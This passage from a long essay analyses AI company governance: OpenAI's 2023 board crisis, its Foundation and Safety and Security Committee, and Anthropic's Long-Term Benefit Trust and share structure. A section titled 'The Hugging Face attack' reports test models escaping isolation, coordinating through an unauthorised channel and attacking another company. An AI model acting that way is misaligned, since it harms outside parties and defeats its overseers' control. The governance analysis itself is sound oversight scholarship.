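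Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Nadella testified that he worried staff would leave en masse. In June 2026 Murati repeated that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted quickly. But the danger came largely from the staff's own threat to leave, and each person who signed the letter making that threat made it more reasonable for the next to sign. Murati and Nadella also had reasons to describe their part in Altman's return as a rescue.

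Nobody has published a survey that could separate these motives. The letter demanded that every director resign, but employees stayed even though the settlement kept D'Angelo on the board, so they may have cared more about who ran the company than about who sat on its board.

### A weak position or poor preparation?

The discouraging reading is that directors cannot remove a chief executive whom the staff and main investor want to keep. OpenAI's directors had a majority and legal control, and still lost within five days. In terms of the removal inequality set out earlier, Microsoft's offer increased both the chance that the team would leave and the harm to the mission if it did, since the same people could have continued their work without a nonprofit board above them.

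Another possible explanation is that this particular board prepared badly. Sutskever told the court that the process seemed rushed, the directors lacked experience and they had received poor legal advice. The board had not warned Microsoft or secured a successor who would defend the decision. Only a day after firing Altman, the directors began asking him about returning, which signalled that pressure might work. Nadella called the episode "amateur city", but he had a large investment to protect and had helped to defeat the board.

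The outside directors of the Delaware family business described earlier prepared quietly before they removed their chief executive, and the removal held. OpenAI's board might also have done better with a documented investigation and a willing successor. But OpenAI's employees could all move together to Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, which already had access to OpenAI's technology, so nobody can say whether preparation would have been enough.

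In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation, which Taylor and Summers had overseen. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

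This agrees fairly well with the directors' own testimony about honesty and oversight. They did not fire Altman to stop the release of a particular dangerous model. The summary is limited, though, because new directors commissioned the review after Altman had returned and OpenAI did not publish the full findings. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

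Safety and candour are also harder to separate than the summary suggests. A part-time director can't inspect every model and has to rely on what the chief executive reports. McCauley testified that the board's main means of overseeing the company was in doubt just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". In a late-night text during the crisis, Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as people across most tasks). This was her paraphrase, but it suggests that the directors cared about his honesty partly because of what he might one day control.

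### Toner and McCauley's conclusion

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance at AI companies will not reliably withstand the pressure to make money. They stood by the dismissal and called for governments to regulate the industry. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investors. Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had already examined the former directors' claims and had rejected the idea that safety concerns required Altman's removal.

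Their argument for regulation may be right, but one failed dismissal cannot establish it. A popular chief executive, a pending share sale and a partner ready to hire the entire staff made OpenAI unusually difficult to govern that week, and the directors added mistakes of their own. The crisis also did not test whether a board could use a narrower power, such as delaying one model until outsiders had checked it, which would give employees much less reason to leave. Still, it shows that a majority and the right to dismiss the chief executive do not guarantee safety-minded directors control of a company, because OpenAI's directors had both and the staff letter still forced them to give up their seats.

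## OpenAI's board since 2023 and the terms set by two attorneys general

After Altman's return, a new board took over the nonprofit, which had full authority over the company. In December 2024 the board proposed giving up most of that authority. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and make grants for health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan in court. At their prompting, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

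OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware and California both set conditions for not objecting. Delaware's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

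### The Foundation's control of the company

The Foundation controls the company through a class of shares called Class N common stock. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the stock, even if its stake is diluted, whereas dilution ends many investors' board seats. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give the stock up.

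According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of the restructuring's critics, either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation began with 26% of the shares, and Microsoft had about 27%, according to The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required about 90% of the remaining votes, including Microsoft's. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, it would require about 83%. Even if shareholders removed a safety-minded director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

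Under OpenAI's corporate charter, the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. This stricter rule replaces the usual PBC balancing duty, so directors may give no weight to what a delay would cost stockholders.

The rule's scope is unclear because the states did not define "safety and security", and by September 2026 OpenAI had not published its own interpretation. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Delaware also made the company adopt the principles of the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The coalition notes that this promise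 is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over models. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail under attack. OpenAI announced his role in September 2024 and named three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his board seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who shared a house with Holden Karnofsky in 2017, joined in September 2026.

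The committee oversees safety and security in model development and release. California's terms require the company to give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over such matters. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers is public.

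Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The board therefore cannot keep him out of a discussion, but this access does not help if managers tell none of the directors about a problem.

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit about how the committee had used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. The company had not pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. It also suggests that directors can delay a model without the staff revolt that followed Altman's dismissal.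 But Kolter's published remarks do not include the models' names or the length of the delays, and a delay that managers readily accept is weak evidence of what would happen if they refused.

### The Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the investigations, roughly 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

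The power to stop releases would not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have demanded stricter safeguards if it had known about the earlier warnings. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the committee knew about them. The committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the Foundation is entitled to free help from the company's staff. If the two disagree about how much help the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, so that board can get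 the committee more help if it lacks staff.

In August OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and slowed some of its training. It released Astra in early September. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents. OpenAI's written policy for deciding when a model is safe to release is its Preparedness Framework. The framework did not specify safeguards for critical capabilities when Not For Private Gain reviewed it that month, although OpenAI had promised an update. The committee may therefore have had to judge Astra without a standard agreed in advance.

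### Who sits on the two boards

Until Christiano joined, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation's board considered removing a company director, most of the voters would be judging themselves or their closest colleagues. The states require OpenAI to give directors who sit on both boards annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot remove this conflict of interest.

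The Foundation's board chooses its own members, without nominations from any outside body. The directors who took over in the 2023 settlement brought Altman back onto the board in March 2024, and most of the people who have joined since then have backgrounds in business, finance or government. In July 2026 the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both the Foundation's board and the company's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website. This does not disqualify them as independent directors, because the company's board decides for itself which relationships could compromise a director's judgement.

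Kolter and Christiano supply most of the board's expertise in AI safety. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the industry were not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year.

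By November he was more worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He thought fixing the security could take six to twelve months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view. If the committee's four original members still serve, he would need the support of two other members to win a vote. It is not publicly known whether he has proposed such a pause to the committee.

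Christiano's appointment may also meet an outstanding requirement from both states that a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and did not mention a seat on the company's. If he has none, he meets Delaware's condition. California's wording is less clear, because it refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

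### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had said it would spend in the year from March. It also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

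The Foundation is a stockholder, so in principle the mission-only rule keeps this money out of safety decisions. But the Foundation funds medical research, and a director might argue that more money for cures serves the mission. OpenAI's board now has a reason to want profits, one that the nonprofit directors of 2023 largely lacked, and it resembles the Hershey trust more than the old Ben & Jerry's board.

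### Who can enforce the terms

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors breach their duties to the mission. California can also enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's consent. If the company barred Kolter from a board meeting, the state could sue over the broken term. Challenging a release that the committee had approved would be much harder, because the state would probably have to show that the directors acted carelessly or put revenue first.

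The agreement gives California regular access to OpenAI. The company's senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in its own Class N rights, and the state can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's expense. But the state would still have to go to court to stop a change. The company must also publish a report every year on its progress towards the mission. It had not published the first by September 2026, a month before the deadline.

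Scholars of charity law have long doubted that attorneys general will use powers like these often. Attorneys general have small charity offices that supervise thousands of organisations. Most are elected, so they have reason to favour cases that matter to local voters. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the Hershey trust from selling the chocolate company, which many local people feared would cost jobs. With OpenAI, local interests may instead discourage an attorney general from acting. California's memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and it includes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there.

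The two attorneys general made OpenAI abandon its first plan, which is more than any donor or member of the public achieved. But OpenAI needed their cooperation then, because it could not safely complete the deal while they might sue. Now they would have to start a dispute themselves, possibly over technical evidence that only OpenAI has.

Private citizens can do much less. They are not parties to the California agreement, and the law generally leaves enforcement of a charity's mission to attorneys general. Even a donor can usually enforce only the conditions of its own gift. In California, a private person can sometimes sue in the attorney general's name, but only with permission.

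The Foundation can enforce its contract with the company, a right the independent Ben & Jerry's directors turned out not to have under their merger agreement. But to do so, the Foundation's board would have to vote to sue the company, and most of the board's members are also directors of the company.

### The planned public offering

In September 2026 Altman ruled out a public offering that year, citing the work still needed on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Money may also have mattered. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which names no source, reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and that it cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected.

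California's terms do not end the Foundation's powers when the company goes public. In September, the coalition Not For Private Gain found that the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the offering. New investors might press for weaker terms, but changing the Class N rights would require the Foundation's consent and notice to California.

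An offering would also make it easier for a stockholder to sue over the PBC balancing duty. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, the 2% stake needed to sue while the company is private would cost $25 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million in shares would be enough. A safety-focused funder could afford that, but it would still have to overcome the law's strong protection for informed and disinterested directors.

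## Anthropic's trust: the seats it fills and what can override it

Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, is separate from the company's board. Its trustees cannot order the company to delay a model, but they choose four of the seven directors, a majority that can give that order.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, offering 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). It also adopted a new charter that gave its co-founders a majority of ordinary stockholder votes, so some well-known descriptions of the Trust are out of date.

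### Class T stock and the trustees

Anthropic created the Trust because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the PBC form does not make directors answerable to anyone except stockholders.

The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's pre-offering *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. It carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so a delay that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost them nothing. A similar fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation billions on paper.

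*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, describes the final prospectus's rules for trustees. There are five trustee positions, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the others.

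Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and the exemption allows Amodei to sit on the committee even though she is an executive. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it gives her a chance to object before the trustees decide.

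### From one seat to four

The Trust began in 2023 with the right to elect one of five directors. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 review of the charter, reports that the number rose to two that July and three that November.

The timing of the last step, the Trust's board majority, depended partly on fundraising. According to the definition quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust would get its majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. New financing can cause an investor to lose its seat, but here it brought the Trust's majority forward by about two and a half years.

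The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees can't veto a release, a contract or the choice of chief executive. If the Trust's four directors approve a release that the trustees consider reckless, the trustees can replace them, but the model may already be public by then. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They can advise the company, but they can't give the Trust's directors binding instructions.

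The Trust has a right to advance notice of some actions. Under the 2024 charter, Anthropic had to give it five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, though it did not know how much that would burden the company. The September 2026 charter also required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026).

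The Ben & Jerry's directors lacked this kind of protection, but five days' notice still gives the trustees very little time to understand a deal, decide whether it is dangerous, and persuade or replace enough directors to stop it. Anthropic could make the right more useful by sending the supporting documents with the notice.

A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the holders of a majority of the votes. The Trust has no stockholder vote on a merger, so it relies on its four directors to block one. The founders can also block a merger with the votes they received in the offering.

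Anthropic should not be able to dilute the Trust's influence by enlarging the board, because the Trust has a right to elect a majority of the authorised seats. If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the Trust would need a fifth seat to keep its majority. Under the 2024 charter, a change that ended this majority would apparently have needed the Trust's consent. AI Lab Watch at first suspected that Anthropic could get around the charter by rewriting the article on board composition, but concluded that another clause prevented this for as long as the Class T stock existed.

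The same clause may matter for bylaws. Magnum removed independent directors from Ben & Jerry's by changing who was eligible to serve. Anthropic's founders now have more than half the ordinary votes, enough to pass a similar bylaw unless the charter forbids it or requires a larger majority. Such a bylaw would make the Trust's right to elect directors much less valuable, because someone else could decide who qualifies.

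### Four votes out of seven

With every seat filled, the Trust's directors can win any ordinary vote by four to three, including a vote to dismiss the chief executive. If one of them sides with management, they lose by the same margin.

According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain matters listed in a private agreement to be approved either by 61% of the directors or by the director whom the preferred stockholders elected. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the Trust's four would have needed a fifth vote or the preferred director's approval. The drafters may have chosen 61% so that three directors on a board of five, or 60%, would also fall short. The rule was gone from the charter by September 2026, before the offering.

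Vacancies are a more immediate problem. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

Suppose the board had divided evenly over whether to release a model. Under Delaware's default rule, a tied motion fails, so three directors could have blocked the release. With a casting vote, the chief executive could have approved the release. A motion to delay it would have failed in either case unless he supported it. With one seat empty, the Trust's directors therefore lost the power to block action as well as to initiate it.

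In a vote on his own dismissal, however, the chief executive could hardly have denied a conflict of interest, so he would probably have lost his casting vote. The motion would still have failed by three to three if he had cast his ordinary vote, but it could have passed by three to two if he had left the room.

The trustees can avoid this problem by keeping a list of vetted candidates. But according to Zinner, the final prospectus added an approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats. If that approval must come from outside the Trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own. A refusal could then leave the board split three to three. In that case, if the tie-break carried over into the public company's charter, the chief executive would again have the deciding vote.

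### What the public offering changed

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and an ordinary investor can buy only one of them on the market.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
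| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The main addition is Class F, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Class F lets them do this without losing control of the general vote.

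In the general vote, stockholders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two of those three, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected the third. The founders can now elect all three, so the outside investors lost their seat, while the Trust still has four.

This also means that nobody can take over the board by buying shares on the market. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but they hold Class N stock and have no general vote. Suppliers' contracts still determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

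The founders vote their special share as a group. A majority normally decides, which takes four founders while all seven remain. Without a majority, the share's votes go the way the Class A stockholders voted, so the public could settle a dispute among the founders. Class F ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them could control 50.1% of the general vote.

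Class T does not expire. Once Class F ends, Class A stockholders will elect the three other directors, and the Trust will keep its majority with no dominant group of founders alongside it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the Trust to run the company at that point, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The board will also become staggered, with members serving three-year terms in three groups of similar size. On a board of seven, only two or three terms will end in any one year. Companies once widely used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but the arrangement could also slow the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless the charter preserves the Trust's power to remove its directors without cause, trustees might have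 to wait up to three years to replace a director they regret choosing.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T stock. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But a PBC's balancing duty is so loose that new directors could follow those provisions and still take far more risk.

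### The failsafe

The failsafe is a power to change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, who helped design it, say it protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Using it requires a supermajority, and Anthropic said the threshold would rise as the Trust gained seats.

AI Lab Watch found the numbers in the 2024 charter, which offered two ways to approve a change to the Trust's provisions.

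| Period | Votes of all stockholders together | Or separate approval by each group |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | 75% | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock |
| From November 2025 | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

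Neither calculation counted the Trust's own stock. At least 75% of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the Trust's four directors would have had to vote for the change. The trustees could try to replace any who seemed likely to. This was strong protection against a charter amendment, but the Trust also operates under a private trust agreement, which could contain another way to override it.

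Anthropic's stockholders can probably override the Trust. According to loops, the company's charter had no provision for this in September 2026, and Class T stock could be turned into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. But Anthropic says stockholders can act without the trustees, so loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

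The 85% figure is therefore a poor guide to the current rule, because it comes from a charter that predates Class F and that Anthropic has since replaced. The separate approvals could not have stayed the same either, because preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public.

The effect of an 85% threshold now would depend heavily on whether Class F votes count. If they do, stockholders other than the founders have at most 49.9% of the votes and cannot end the Trust without the founders. Their actual share is a few points lower because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The founders could not reach 85% alone either, since they would need another 34.9 percentage points beyond their Class F votes, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

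The old threshold was a percentage of all outstanding votes, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Many small investors in listed companies don't vote. If holders of only 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founders would need support from about 87% of the shares voted.

If Class F votes do not count, the outsiders would not need that share's support, but the threshold would be harder to reach. At 80% turnout, even a unanimous Class A vote would fail. The founders' own Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of the company's stock, and a larger fraction of Class A because many big holders have non-voting shares. The founders might come close to blocking a change by voting no with these shares alone.

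Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing suggests a third arrangement, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which has no claim on profits and votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, a power that Anthropic once said belonged to stockholders now depends mainly on people who work at the company.

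The trust agreement also lets the company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the Trust's terms. AI Lab Watch first worried that this might make it easy to subvert the trustees. An independent person later told the site's author that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules, though the author had not verified this. The explanation is plausible, because a trust for a purpose has no individual beneficiary who could sue, so someone else must be able to enforce its terms. But this clause does not give the public that power, and no attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California has with OpenAI.

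### Is the Trust independent enough?

Critics of the failsafe argue that it leaves the trustees with only as much power as others will tolerate. It can limit the trustees even if nobody uses it. If trustees expect to lose their powers after blocking a profitable model, they may choose directors who would never block one, and the Trust would appear to outsiders to work smoothly for years.

The public offering makes this worse in one respect, because the chief executive and the president, whom the Trust exists partly to oversee, both belong to the group that controls Class F. If founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust, and the Trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his sister, five long-standing colleagues and the staff could decide whether the trustees kept their powers. Anthropic's employees might be able to use their votes instead of threatening to resign, as OpenAI's employees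 had to do to get Sam Altman back.

Supporters think investors accept a mission board only because of the failsafe. Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. On this view, trustees who know they can be overruled have a reason to explain themselves and to choose their disputes carefully.

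But Fried and Reiter were writing before the founders received Class F. If outside investors now need the founders' help to use the failsafe, it no longer protects those investors from a mission that the founders and trustees share. Investors still bought about $93.5 billion of stock, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not need to offer them that protection. However, demand for shares in a leading AI company during a boom is weak evidence of what investors will accept in general.

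I find the critics more persuasive about a conflict with the founders than about one with investors. Outside investors cannot elect any directors, and ending the Trust would require overwhelming support if the threshold is anything like the old one. The trustees are well placed to defend a safety decision that the founders also want, but much less secure if the founders want to take the risk.

Even then, the Trust's directors could probably impose a short delay. A board majority can postpone a release in an afternoon, while a listed company usually needs weeks to organise a stockholder vote. A long pause or a new chief executive would give opponents time to organise. Anthropic could strengthen the Trust by publishing the trust agreement and requiring a delay of several months before any vote to end the Trust took effect. During those months, the trustees could explain publicly what they had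 tried to stop.

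## Who has held the Anthropic trust's seats and what the trust has changed

Anthropic's board picked the Trust's first five trustees after a year-long search, and they took office in 2023. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the company wanted expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. The trustees have chosen every later member themselves, in consultation with the company. Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five still serving in autumn 2026.

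### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Served | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | From 2023 | Still serving |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 | To lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
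| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | From June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026 | To take a job at Anthropic |
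| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | From October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust has five seats but does not appear to have filled all of them at once since Matheny left. It had only three trustees for about 14 months from April 2024, and again for parts of 2026. Stubbs took one of two open seats when he joined, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

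Bahl and Robinson left without any public complaint. Anthropic (2026) wrote that they had "concluded their terms" but did not explain why the terms were not renewed. Robinson praised the company's lasting commitment to safety. Such statements are weak evidence either way, since few people criticise an organisation in its own announcement of their departure.

Cuéllar left the Trust when Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, a little over six months after he became a trustee. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) linked the appointment to the company's disputes over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. The Trust bars its members from owning shares so that they have nothing to gain from pleasing the company, but the prospect of a well-paid job there could give them a reason to please it. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's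 decisions as a trustee. A rule against joining the company for a year or two after leaving the Trust would reduce the problem.

Trustees also earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, an unnamed person told Cory Weinberg of The Information, a technology news site. The pay does not depend on Anthropic's profits, but it gives a trustee one more reason to want another term.

Stubbs has a smaller connection to the company. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Claude while he was an adviser there. Less than three weeks before he joined the Trust, Harvard announced that he was leaving that role, though he stayed on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

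### Drift or useful breadth?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* and the discussion below it, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch counted Matheny and Christiano as the Trust's two AI safety experts. Both had left by the end of May 2024. He worried that the Trust might replace them with people from other fields and choose directors without a safety background, and it has since done both.

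When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it listed the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, but not AI safety. Yet its registration statement that October still put AI safety first among the fields in which trustees were meant to have expertise. Christiano, the only trustee to have made his career in alignment research, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

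The loss matters because someone has to judge whether a reassuring test result can be trusted. A trustee who has designed such tests is more likely to notice that the company ran the wrong one. The trustees also need to recognise that skill in potential directors. If no trustee knows the field well, they may rely on Anthropic's executives to say who is good at it.

The argument for trustees with broad experience is that the Trust's main job is to choose directors rather than inspect models. Anthropic says that AI will affect global health, international security and society, and the newer trustees know more about those subjects than a machine learning researcher would. Bernanke led a central bank through a financial crisis and has little need of Anthropic's approval. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. Anthropic chose Fontaine for his national security experience,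 which is useful when governments both want to buy AI models and worry about them.

A trustee's job title also doesn't always reveal their views. Bernanke endorsed a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology, and has written about whether researchers can reproduce work done with AI. Safety experts may be harder to keep as trustees, since Matheny and Christiano both left because of other work on AI policy or safety.

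These are good reasons to appoint a former central banker, but they do not explain why a five-seat trust with at least one seat empty for almost three years could not also find one alignment researcher. "Drift" therefore seems the fairer description, even though some of the appointments look strong. The trustees could easily correct it by appointing an alignment researcher to the open seat.

### The directors it chose

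Anthropic announced the Trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

None of them came from AI safety. Narasimhan's experience may be the closest substitute, because a drug company has to show regulators evidence that a product is safe before selling it. Anthropic credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

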